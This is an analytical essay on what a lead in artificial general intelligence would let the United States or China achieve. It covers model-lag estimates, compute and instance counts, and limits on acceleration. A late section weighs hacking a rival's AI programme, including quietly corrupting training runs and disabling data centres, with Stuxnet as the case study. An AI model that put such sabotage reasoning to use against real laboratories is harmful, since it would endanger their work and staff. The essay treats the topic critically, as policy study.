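# What the United States or China would do with a lead in artificial general intelligence

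## The question: what comes after winning the race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of tasks. Much American policy assumes that the United States must build it before China does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump's short version of this view: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Much less research addresses what the winner would do next. If the United States won, China would still have its laboratories, engineers and nuclear weapons, and might well have its own AGI a year or two later. Possible uses of the lead in the meantime range from sabotage and air strikes to selling Beijing the technology or growing richer.

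Superintelligence is more capable than AGI and far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An instance is one running copy of an AI model. A trained model can run in as many copies as the hardware allows, so the first state with AGI, the leader, could have millions of instances working at once. The follower is the rival still trying to build AGI, and the window is the time between the leader's first AGI and the follower's. It may be hard to tell when the window starts and ends. Rendall and colleagues note that a few people think AGI has already arrived, and *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, allows that AGI's emergence may be neither sudden nor observable.

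### The commission's recommendation

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to report every year on the security implications of economic relations with China. On 19 November 2024 the commission published 32 recommendations. Its top recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." AGI. The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) proposed that the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also proposed that the secretary of defense give AI supplies a "DX rating", the top level in the system that decides whose orders suppliers must fill first. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

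The journalist Garrison Lovely answered the same day in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the report's 793 pages, all in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it. China's 2017 AI plan sets the goal of leading the world by 2030, but Lovely read its targets as ordinary industrial ambition.

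Lovely also objected to the commission's definition of AGI, which describes it both as "as good as or better than" humans and as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task. These are different levels of capability, and a leader with millions of competent artificial office workers has different options from a leader with superintelligence. People who disagree about the value of a lead often have different levels in mind.

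Later evidence gives little support to Helberg's claim. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, China's main AI strategy of August 2025, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The CNAS report finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, though it is less central there than in Silicon Valley. These findings do not mean that China is far behind. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a staff paper for the USCC, put the best American models only narrowly ahead.

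Two months after the recommendation appeared, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) judged that it had not yet significantly influenced American military or industrial policy. Commissioners kept defending it. In an interview with Axios (2025), Michael Kuiken called it critical for the United States to be "the first mover" and described how the contracts might work. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken preferred that the American government have the capability rather than the Chinese one. The argument still has a gap, because neither Kuiken nor the commission's vice chair, Randall Schriver, went on to say what the first mover would do with its position.

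### "Then what?"

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen focused on that gap, first in a comment on Lovely's article and then in a longer version, *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*.

Gwern's starting point was a podcast by the physicist Steve Hsu, who had just visited Shanghai and Beijing. In Gwern's summary, nobody there wanted an AGI race, and the Chinese expected to let the Americans pay for the discovery, catch up within a few years and make the money. But Hsu himself spoke of national plans for data centres and domestic chips, and of confidence that China would not fall far behind in the race for AGI. If Hsu is right, the charge that America would be racing alone looks weaker, and the question of what comes after winning gets harder, because a rival who is already trying needs less time to catch up.

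The next step in the argument is a scenario in which race advocates get most of what they want. The United States races and gets AGI first, a year before China or "two at the most", and demonstrates it publicly. Xi Jinping sees how badly China has misjudged things, declares a national emergency and orders a crash programme, and other countries start their own.

These followers have an easier job than the leader had. They know that AGI is possible, they increasingly know how to build it, and they can borrow, steal or imitate the original. Fear also makes them willing to spend more. So the American victory starts the race that was supposed to justify it, and the leader has about a year to put its millions of AGIs to use. Gwern writes the plan as a four-line joke, with a row of question marks between everybody else's race and "profit!", because it doesn't say what the leader would do after winning.

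Gwern offers some candidates for the missing line:

- hacking Chinese AI programmes on a massive scale, with anything short of nuclear war permitted;
- persuading the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and to approve American air strikes on the Chinese mainland;
- sharing AGI with the Chinese Communist Party, or licensing it, to buy the party off;
- doing nothing in particular, and enjoying economic growth above 10% for a year until the Chinese AGIs arrive.

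The leader could also try to disarm the rival completely, including its nuclear weapons, or use its lead to slow down and proceed more cautiously.

In the longer version, Gwern adds a demand that advocates say who "you" are. An analyst may have an excellent exit strategy, but a president, a legislature and perhaps a company would have to carry it out, in a political situation nobody can now describe. Gwern expects governments to choose an easier stopgap, and asks advocates to explain why a government wouldn't.

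Gwern also rejects a popular way of dodging the question, letting the AGIs work out what to do, because a cleverer planner does not help if the leader is unwilling to carry out any plan that would work. Gwern draws a comparison with the Manhattan Project, arguing that once it was clear that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious bomb project, its leaders should have asked what an American bomb would lead to, since its existence would make the Soviet Union want one. John von Neumann's proposal to bomb Moscow at once might in theory have kept the American monopoly, but the United States was never going to do it.

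This part of the case is strong against AGI as defined above but somewhat weaker against superintelligence, which could in principle find an option that nobody has listed. Still, there is some reason to think the list is not hopelessly incomplete. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on how AI might let one actor dominate the rest, argues that early superintelligence would probably reach technologies people already foresee before unimagined ones. It gives the example of atomic bombs, which H. G. Wells described in a 1914 novel. In any case, a government that funds a race in the hope of finding an unknown option is making a bet, and Gwern complains that the race's supporters present this bet as a strategy.

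A leader might also try to avoid the alarm by keeping its AGI secret, but that looks difficult. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that current cybersecurity cannot stop a determined state from stealing a model.

### A contest without a finish line

Steven Adler, a former researcher on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, reached a similar conclusion through a different argument. The follower's AI still matters after the leader has built its own, whereas a real race is decided once someone crosses the finish line. Adler's example is nuclear command and control, the network through which leaders give orders to their nuclear forces. If China builds an AI that can disrupt the American network some small percentage of the time, the United States has a serious problem, even if its own AI can disrupt the Chinese network far more reliably.

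On this view, the leader gets a good outcome only if it keeps the follower from ever reaching certain capabilities and can verify that the follower has stopped. China has the same interest in stopping the United States, which is why Adler sees room for a bargain.

Adler's argument is strongest where a single success can do terrible damage. It is weaker where the stakes are commercial, because a country that comes second in economic growth loses money and influence, and its rival's second-best system does not threaten to kill anyone. A leader could also use its lead to strengthen its defences, so that the follower's first AGI faces stronger defences than the leader's did. It is uncertain how much they could improve in a year or two, but Adler's point holds unless they could improve a great deal.

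### What advocates of a lead reply

People who favour racing have an answer, and the best version of it is that the follower never really catches up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that a lead of "mere months could be decisive", because in that time AI might go from roughly human level to far beyond it, with military power to match. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects this and similar passages and sets out the final step of the argument, which is that past a certain point the leader can hold its advantage indefinitely or widen it. On this view, the follower still gets AGI after a year or two, but by then the leader has something much better.

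Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has been more specific than most about how to use a lead. In the "entente strategy" from his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, as Transformer describes it, a group of democracies would scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. They would then offer authoritarian states a share of the economic benefits in exchange for becoming liberal democracies. States that refused would face a superior military. This plan has a stated goal, which is what Gwern asked for, but it requires the Chinese Communist Party to give up power in response to the offer.

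Some officials in Washington instead define winning as gaining market share. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, described it as a state of affairs in which "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Gwern's question mostly doesn't apply to this goal, because it requires neither AGI nor a window of advantage. For the same reason, the goal can't justify a Manhattan Project for AGI.

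Aschenbrenner's answer depends on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for the leading project "to achieve complete world domination". For a state, this means a lead large enough for it to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position.

The American atomic monopoly after 1945 is the obvious historical test, but it does not settle much, because the United States did not try to dominate the world by bombing Soviet cities. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant thought that the United States could have succeeded if it had been willing to bomb them. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing most of its manufacturing capacity and much of its army in 1941 and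 1942, and would hardly have collapsed after losing a few more cities.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a state could get far enough ahead in AI to gain a decisive advantage. Against a nuclear power, this may require a very large lead, and rivals who expect to end up subservient have strong reasons to steal the technology or attack the project before then. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, opposes the strategy but notes that some important decision-makers take it seriously. Its open questions include what such an advantage would look like and how intelligent the AI would have to be.

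### Three claims and four tests

Much of the confusion comes from mixing up three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a lead is worth having. Kuiken's preference for American over Chinese control supports this, as would any economic gain, however brief. The second is that the leader can use its lead to change what the rival does. The CNAS paper stresses that this is not automatic, because the state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and could fail. The third and boldest claim is that the leader can make its superiority permanent. If only the first claim is true, a lead is worth some money and effort, but probably not a crash programme that frightens a nuclear power into starting its own. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) pressed Amodei on this point in September 2026, asking, "Lead on which capabilities, by how much, and for how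 long?"

The same doubts apply to a Chinese lead. If a year of supremacy would give Washington nothing it was willing to use, a Chinese year is less frightening too, unless Beijing would take greater risks or could do more with the time. Anyone who wants the United States to race purely for defensive reasons therefore also needs to explain what China could do with a lead.

*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* tightens Bostrom's definition by requiring that an actor have both the ability and the "plausible political will" to halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing its own. A weapon that its owner would never use does not count. Adding time limits and the risk of retaliation to ability and will gives four tests for any proposed use of a lead.

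1. Can the leader do it within the window? A plan that needs new factories, a rebuilt navy or a long negotiation may still be under way when the follower's AGI arrives.
2. Does it stop the follower, or only delay it? Delay has value if the leader has a use for the extra time. Otherwise Gwern's question comes back a year later, with an angrier rival.
3. What does it provoke? The follower can retaliate, and if it sees the plan coming it can act first.
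4. Would a government order it? The people who decide would have to accept the casualties, the legal objections and the chance of failure, on advice from systems that they had known for only a few months.

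## How long the lead would last and how much could be done in it

A plan that takes a year won't help a country whose lead lasts six months. Nobody can measure the lead before AGI exists, so the best stand-in is the current gap between American and Chinese models. Most careful measurements in 2026 put that gap between two and eight months. Gwern's scenario gave the leader a year or two, which looks too long on present evidence.

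### The gap between released models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into one index of capability. American developers built every model at the top of this index from 2023 to the end of 2025.

In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated by then. CAISI used a method from school examinations, which estimates each model's ability θ and each task's difficulty δ together from the results. A model's chance of solving a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, so it has an even chance when the task's difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then looked for the earlier American model whose ability matched the Chinese model's. On CAISI's ability scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and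 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. With that difference, if DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) applied the same method to a newer Chinese model in July.

Other measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. A model's weights are the numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them can run it. Most Chinese laboratories publish theirs, so the lag of open-weight models is a fair guide to the lag of Chinese ones, though Alibaba and others keep some models closed. Epoch AI publishes one such comparison. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) makes another, counting back from the day a developer published a model's weights to the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

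| Source | Date | Model or models compared with the American or closed frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | From January 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
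| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot | 93 days |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. The gap also looks smaller on easy tests. On a set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a non-public CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

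For the same reason, a gap in scores is a poor measure of a lead in time. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the difference between the best American and Chinese models as 2.7%. That could represent a few weeks of work or most of a year, depending on how hard the remaining points are to gain. The leading country would want AGI for unfamiliar jobs, so the private tests are probably the better guide, and their results support the longer estimates. A lead of half a year, give or take a few months, seems a fair estimate.

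The lag also depends on when models are released. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that when Moonshot opened access to the model on 23 October 2026, only one other model scored higher on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. A month later, no better Chinese open-weight model had come out, so the lag had grown to 93 days, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was well ahead.

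All these figures also measure a backward-looking gap. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, the time the follower still needs to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal only if the follower keeps up its pace. The forward-looking gap is the one that matters to a state deciding what to do with a lead, but nobody can observe it until it has closed.

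### Models that laboratories keep to themselves

The lead would begin when a laboratory first had AGI running in-house, which might be well before it released the model. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. In principle, one can find the true gap by taking the gap between releases, adding the time the leader kept its model private, and subtracting the time the follower did.

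Suppose a Chinese laboratory releases a model three months after an American laboratory releases a comparable one. If the American laboratory held its model back for six months and the Chinese one for only a month, the true gap is eight months. If the Chinese laboratory held its model back longer than the American one did, the true gap may be close to nothing. Outsiders don't know how long either laboratory waited, so this uncertainty could easily be larger than all the disagreements over benchmarks.

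The length of a lead would probably change once AGI was in sight. A leader that stopped releasing models would give up revenue, but it would also prevent the follower from learning from them. Public measurements of the lead would then become useless at about the time governments most wanted them.

### How the follower catches up

Gwern argues that a follower has the easier job because it knows what is possible and can imitate the leader. This is already true of today's models. After OpenAI's o1 showed that models improve by reasoning at length before they answer, DeepSeek produced a rival, DeepSeek-R1, 130 days behind by Raschka's measure. Open publication also lets Chinese laboratories build on each other's work. Luong credits this sharing with keeping them near the frontier despite their shortage of computing hardware, and counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family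 on one sharing site.

Hiring the leader's staff gives a rival knowledge that laboratories don't publish, especially about failed experiments. An engineer who spent two years on the leader's training runs can tell a new employer which ideas to skip.

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs, which passes on part of its ability. The follower needs only ordinary customer access, perhaps through many accounts. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder saw some support for this in tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The model had done very well on general benchmarks, but UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the latest leading models at hacking. Distillation might explain this pattern, but Moonshot might also have simply concentrated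 on popular benchmarks, so the test results alone don't prove the accusation. In either case, distillation is limited because a model that only imitates another has no obvious way to surpass it.

Stealing the weights avoids that loss of ability, because the thief gets the whole model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights. Stored at one byte each, a common format for running large models, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in a little over six hours. If an American AGI were of similar size, a single undetected breach could end the lead within a day. The thief would still need chips to run the model and might not know how to train its successor.

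Compute, the hardware and running time available to train and run models, is the main limit on how quickly a follower can catch up. A company with less compute has to make do with smaller training runs and fewer experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times more on compute than the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. American export controls on chips help keep the difference large.

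A follower that steals or builds AGI but has a tenth of the leader's hardware can run about a tenth as many copies, so the leader may keep an advantage in numbers long after it stops being the only country with AGI. That advantage helps most with jobs that millions of workers can share, and much less where one good idea or one successful attack decides the outcome.

If China led, the United States would still have more compute, so American laboratories could train a comparable model sooner and run more copies of it. A Chinese laboratory that kept publishing its weights would give them the model on the day of release, though Beijing would have strong reason to stop this. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. A Chinese lead would probably be shorter than an American one, unless it came from an idea that outsiders couldn't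 guess.

### When a small lead grows

A lead in AGI could last because AGI could do AI research. The leader would use copies of its AGI to design the next model, which would then do the research better and faster. The follower would still depend mostly on human researchers and would fall further behind each month.

If AGI makes research k times faster and the follower reaches AGI w months after the leader, the leader makes k × w months' worth of ordinary progress in between. With a six-month lead and a fivefold speed-up, that is 30 months' worth, roughly the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, to Claude Fable 5.2 at the end of 2026. On these numbers, the leader's AI would be far better than the follower's first AGI.

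But the gap in time would still be six months. Once the follower has AGI, its research speeds up too, and it moves along the same path six months behind. If progress later levels off, the follower nearly catches up six months after that. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader chooses to use the superiority it gains from compounding to stop the follower, or if the follower lacks the compute to progress at the same speed.

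Even the temporary version needs several assumptions:

- AGI must be able to do nearly all of the research, including deciding which experiments are worth running.
- Experiments must not hold it back. If waiting for training runs takes up a fifth of research time, then infinitely fast thinking makes the whole process only five times faster.
- New improvements must not become harder to find faster than the AI researchers get better at finding them.
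- The leader must keep its discoveries from leaking, since the follower can steal the improved model as well as the original.
- The leader must trust the systems that design their own successors, or else spend part of the window checking them.

Compute also limits what both sides can do. A follower with few chips can't run many experiments, however clever its AGI is. Even a leader with plenty of chips has to divide them between research and the work that was supposed to make the lead useful, such as defence planning, medicine or industry.

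According to IFP, a Washington think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The letter rests partly on the claim that the companies are close to fully automating AI research. The signatories' views carry some weight because they see unreleased systems, but they chose to sign and may not be representative of their colleagues. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling about every month. This measures how much AI the researchers use, not how much faster they get results. Such growth also can't last long, since a year of monthly doubling would multiply the total by about 4,000.

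If compounding were already substantial, the gap between released models should be widening, but two of the three comparisons here show it narrowing. Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag of open models at six to ten months at the start of 2025 and later at four to seven, according to The Decoder. Among the Chinese flagships in Raschka's comparison, the lag at release fell from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows the lag growing slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Overall, this is evidence against compounding at present levels of automation. It is weaker evidence about AGI, partly because the leaders' best systems may be private and partly because followers already use AI in their own research.

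RAND, an American research organisation, has proposed the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early AGI lead that becomes lasting and self-reinforcing. On current evidence, it is safer to plan for a temporary head start. A government would lose little if it planned for a six-month lead and got two years, whereas planning for permanent superiority could leave it partway through a dangerous course of action when its rival develops AGI.

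### How many instances the leader could run

The leader's workforce depends on three quantities:

instances = accelerators × output per accelerator ÷ output that one instance needs

Analysts convert different types of accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, into equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes to Google's design, equal to 2 million H100s. That is a reasonable, even cautious, size to assume for a leader's fleet, since it counts only one supplier's output for one quarter.

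Models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If each instance needs 50 tokens a second, much faster than a person reads, and each H100-equivalent produces 100, then 2 million H100-equivalents could run 4 million instances (2 million × 100 ÷ 50). The output of each accelerator is uncertain because it depends on the size of a model that doesn't exist yet. A model that needed ten times as much compute per token would allow 400,000 instances, and one that needed a tenth as much would allow 40 million.

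Prices give a rough check. Anthropic was spending nearly $40 billion a year on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Willison's comparison implies a price of $20 per million tokens of output for Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's best models. An instance writing 50 tokens a second all year produces about 1.6 billion tokens, which would cost around $32,000 at that price. Anthropic's compute budget would pay for about 1.3 million such instances, or 2.5 million at the lower price that Moonshot charges for Kimi K3.1 Pro. These counts are too high in that they leave out the cost of the text that instances read, but too low in that customer prices include the seller's margin. Still, two quite different methods both give a number in the millions, as Gwern assumed.

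If each instance worked at a human pace for 168 hours a week, 4 million of them would put in the hours of about 17 million full-time employees. The number of instances would also grow during the lead. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, and at that rate 4 million instances would become 18 million a year later. A government that wanted more instances sooner could take over more hardware, since most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers, according to another Epoch AI analysis.

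The seventeen million workers would all be copies of one model or a few, so they would tend to share the same blind spots. A million of them might check a plan and all miss the same mistake.

### Work that nobody can hurry

Millions of instances can design a ship in an afternoon, perhaps, but a shipyard still has to build it. Computer engineers have a formula for this, Amdahl's law, which they use to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. If a project normally takes T years, a fraction f of it resists acceleration, and AGI makes the rest s times faster, the new duration is:

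T × (f + (1 − f) ÷ s)

Suppose a weapons project takes five years, and one of those years goes to building and testing the weapon and training troops, at a pace AGI can't change. If AGI makes the other four years of work ten times faster, the project takes 1.4 years. If it makes that work a hundred times faster, the project still takes just over a year. No further speedup of that work, and no number of AGI instances, can bring the total below one year.

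By the same formula, a five-year project can be finished in six months only if the part that can't be sped up takes at most a tenth of the original schedule. For three months, the limit is a twentieth. Software often meets that condition, but other projects have steps that are harder to shorten. A new missile has to fly before anyone relies on it, a factory needs machines and electricity, and soldiers need practice with unfamiliar equipment.

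The leader could reduce delays from manufacturing and testing. It could choose projects that use hardware it already owns, such as writing better software for existing drones. Simulation might replace some physical tests, although generals may hesitate to trust a weapon that has worked only on a computer. The leader could also build factories before AGI arrives and design the products later, but it would have to guess correctly what the AGI's designs will require.

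An accelerated project can also be worth finishing after the window closes. If leader and follower both need a year to build a weapon and the follower starts six months later, the leader has the weapon to itself for six months. The advantage is weaker, and sometimes lost, because the follower by then has its own AGI, which it can use to copy the design, prepare a defence or steal the plans. A plan to stop the follower from getting AGI, however, has to succeed before the window closes.

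### Whether anyone would notice

In his CNAS paper, Jacob Stokes divides the approach to AGI into four phases. In the first, both states are pursuing AGI. In the second, one is about to reach it. In the third, which is the window, only one has it, and in the fourth, both do. Stokes warns that the phases may blur together if AGI arrives gradually or unobserved, which would change the calculations of policymakers on both sides.

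A model can trail by different amounts in different fields. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about six months behind overall, for example, but four months behind in hacking. AGI could also arrive unevenly, passing human performance in programming a year or more before it can run a laboratory or plan a campaign. The leading country would then have leads that started and ended at different times in different fields, and if it waited for full AGI, it might lose the most useful one before using it.

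Experts also disagree about systems that anyone can examine. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued in a report that China had caught up. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce summarised his report under a headline that put the gap at a couple of weeks. The American and British testers, however, found the model well behind in hacking. If specialists can differ by months over a public model, an intelligence agency is unlikely to estimate precisely how advanced a secret one is. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, covers this ambiguous period before AGI.

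Overestimating or underestimating the leader's progress could do harm. A leader that doesn't recognise its own AGI wastes its lead, and one that announces AGI before achieving it prompts the follower to start a crash programme. The follower might also wrongly conclude that the leader is about to reach AGI and decide it must act at once. That risk makes Stokes's second phase dangerous even if the third never comes.

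Stokes recommends that the United States develop a technically sophisticated way to track both the inputs to AGI and the main performance thresholds of advanced systems. Inputs such as chips and electricity are hard to hide at scale, but tracking them would miss an advance that came from a better method on existing hardware. Thresholds are more useful if governments tie them to particular plans. For instance, a state that wants AGI to harden its networks can test whether its models find and repair flaws faster than attackers exploit them. It can start using the models for this once they do, even if people disagree about whether they count as AGI.

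## Hacking the rival's AI programme

Gwern's first suggestion for using the lead was to hack Chinese AI programmes on a massive scale. Hacking is closer to what governments already do than any other way of holding a rival back by force. Intelligence agencies routinely break into foreign networks, they can deny it afterwards, and usually nobody dies. AGI could also help almost immediately, because most of the work is writing and testing software. That speed matters to a country with a six-month lead, which can't wait for new factories.

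After breaking in, the attackers would have to do damage that the follower couldn't repair in a few days, and then either stay hidden or keep going once the follower found them. They would also have to repeat the damage for as long as the follower kept trying to build AGI, since a three-month setback would only delay the follower's AGI by three months.

### How long the damage would last

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe sabotage ranging from covert operations that degrade a rival's training runs to physical attacks that disable its data centres. They consider such sabotage relatively easy and expect the threat of it to restrain both sides, a situation they call mutual assured AI malfunction. The damage may well be easy to cause, but the follower's backups and spare sites limit how long it lasts.

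An attack on a training run does more harm if it goes unnoticed. Laboratories save copies of a large model, called checkpoints, as they train it. If attackers openly wreck a run, the laboratory goes back to the last good checkpoint and loses perhaps a few days, plus the time it needs to clean its systems. If they corrupt the run quietly, the laboratory has to throw away all the training done since the corruption began. If the staff take two months to notice and three more weeks to find the cause, they lose nearly three months.

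Quiet corruption can do only limited damage to a model, though, because developers test their models throughout training and usually notice errors big enough to ruin one. The errors they miss may leave the model almost as good. Tampering with small experiments could do more lasting harm. If a good idea appears to fail, researchers may drop it, and backups won't help because nobody knows that anything is missing. This harm is hard to quantify. Chinese laboratories publish a lot and build on each other's work, so a false result at one might not mislead the others for long.

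The delay from disabling data centres is easier to estimate. If attackers put a fraction p of the follower's compute out of action for r months, and the follower can move its work to the remaining sites, then:

delay ≈ p × r months

Disabling one of ten equal sites for six months delays the follower by about 18 days. Disabling all ten for two weeks delays it by two weeks. To cause a six-month delay, the attackers would have to keep half of the follower's compute offline for a year.

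Malware that erases or locks computers won't cause a long delay for an operator with good offline backups. Wrecking the power or cooling equipment might, since a large transformer can take more than a year to replace, but physical damage is much harder to cause through a computer. The follower could also shorten the delay by requisitioning hardware from other companies, though this would be harder for China, which has fewer chips to spare than the United States.

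Stealing the follower's research would not in itself delay its programme. The leader already knows how to build AGI, so it would learn little about that from the follower. But it could learn how far the follower had got, which would be very useful to a government that doesn't know how long its lead will last. Deleting the stolen files would achieve little against a programme with backups and engineers who remember what they did. Nobody can delete every copy of the published weights of Chinese models, because people all over the world have downloaded them.

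These estimates all assume that the follower is well prepared. A laboratory with poor backups, or with its best work at a single site, could lose much more.

### What Stuxnet achieved

The best evidence of how long hacking can delay a programme comes from Stuxnet, a computer worm (a program that copies itself between machines). The United States and Israel built it to damage the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at its Natanz plant. Much of what outsiders know about the operation comes from David Sanger's *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012), a New York Times article based on interviews with anonymous officials who took part.

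The work began in 2006. The attackers first needed months to map the plant's control systems. They then rebuilt part of the plant in American laboratories, using centrifuges of the type Libya had given up, and practised until they could destroy one. Zero Day's *Going Nuclear*, a timeline of attacks on the Iranian programme, dates the first version of the worm to 2007. When President George W. Bush left office in January 2009, the attackers had not yet caused any wholesale destruction.

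Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, according to an analysis of international inspectors' reports in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). Sanger's sources date a loss of about the same size to the summer of 2010, and it isn't clear how to reconcile the two accounts. Either way, more than three years passed between the idea for the attack and its main result. A leader with six months to act would have to work at least six times as fast.

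The damage was modest. Iran lost a little over a tenth of the almost 8,700 centrifuges it had installed. Perhaps 10% of this model broke down each year anyway, so the attack did about as much harm as a year of ordinary breakage. USIP's *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks* says Stuxnet might explain a big part of the losses but still calls them unexplained. Iran's output of low-enriched uranium rose significantly in the same three months, though Albright and colleagues suspect that Iran had planned to produce more.

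Estimates of the delay to Iran's programme range from nothing to three years:

- Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA when the attacks began, put it at two to three years, according to O'Reilly's *Strategic Cyber Effects*.
- The Obama administration's internal estimate, which Sanger reported, was 18 months to two years.
- Rebecca Slayton, a Cornell researcher, put it at fewer than three months in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*.
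- Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, found the evidence of any effect circumstantial and thought that the attack may have helped Tehran on balance.

The two long estimates come from people inside the governments that ran the operation, who had some reason to think well of it. The sceptics looked at what the plant produced. Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute.

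Production figures alone can't show how long Stuxnet delayed Iran, because Iran might have expanded faster without the attack. Albright's institute later concluded, according to Dawn, that Stuxnet had delayed the plant's planned expansion and used up scarce replacement centrifuges. Sanger said in an interview for GBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012) that nobody will ever know whether Iran would otherwise have built far better machines. Still, a delay of some months fits the evidence better than one of two years.

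Even this result took a great deal of presidential attention. Bush authorised the operation himself, despite his doubts, and urged Barack Obama to keep it going. Obama received updates every few weeks and approved each new step. In the summer of 2010, a programming error let the worm escape from Natanz and spread around the world. Obama asked his advisers, "Should we shut this thing down?" and then decided to continue.

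For a long time the Iranians blamed the centrifuge failures on bad parts or their own mistakes. When a few centrifuges failed, they shut down whole groups of 164 to look for the cause. They fired people, and they came to trust their instruments so little that they posted staff inside the plant to report by radio what they saw. These reactions may have set Iran back more than the broken machines did, but they depended on the sabotage staying secret.

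After Stuxnet was discovered, Iran announced a military cyber unit. In 2012 it attacked with malware that wipes computers, according to Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*. Barzashka argued, in remarks quoted by Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, that Stuxnet also made Iran more careful about protecting its nuclear sites, which would make a second attack harder.

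The delay Stuxnet caused may still have been worthwhile. *The troubling Stuxnet effect*, an opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor, argues that it held Iran back long enough for diplomats to reach the 2015 nuclear deal. If so, a few months of sabotage helped to produce several years of limits on enrichment. But the first Trump administration left the deal in 2018, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including Natanz.

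### Whether Stuxnet proves American will

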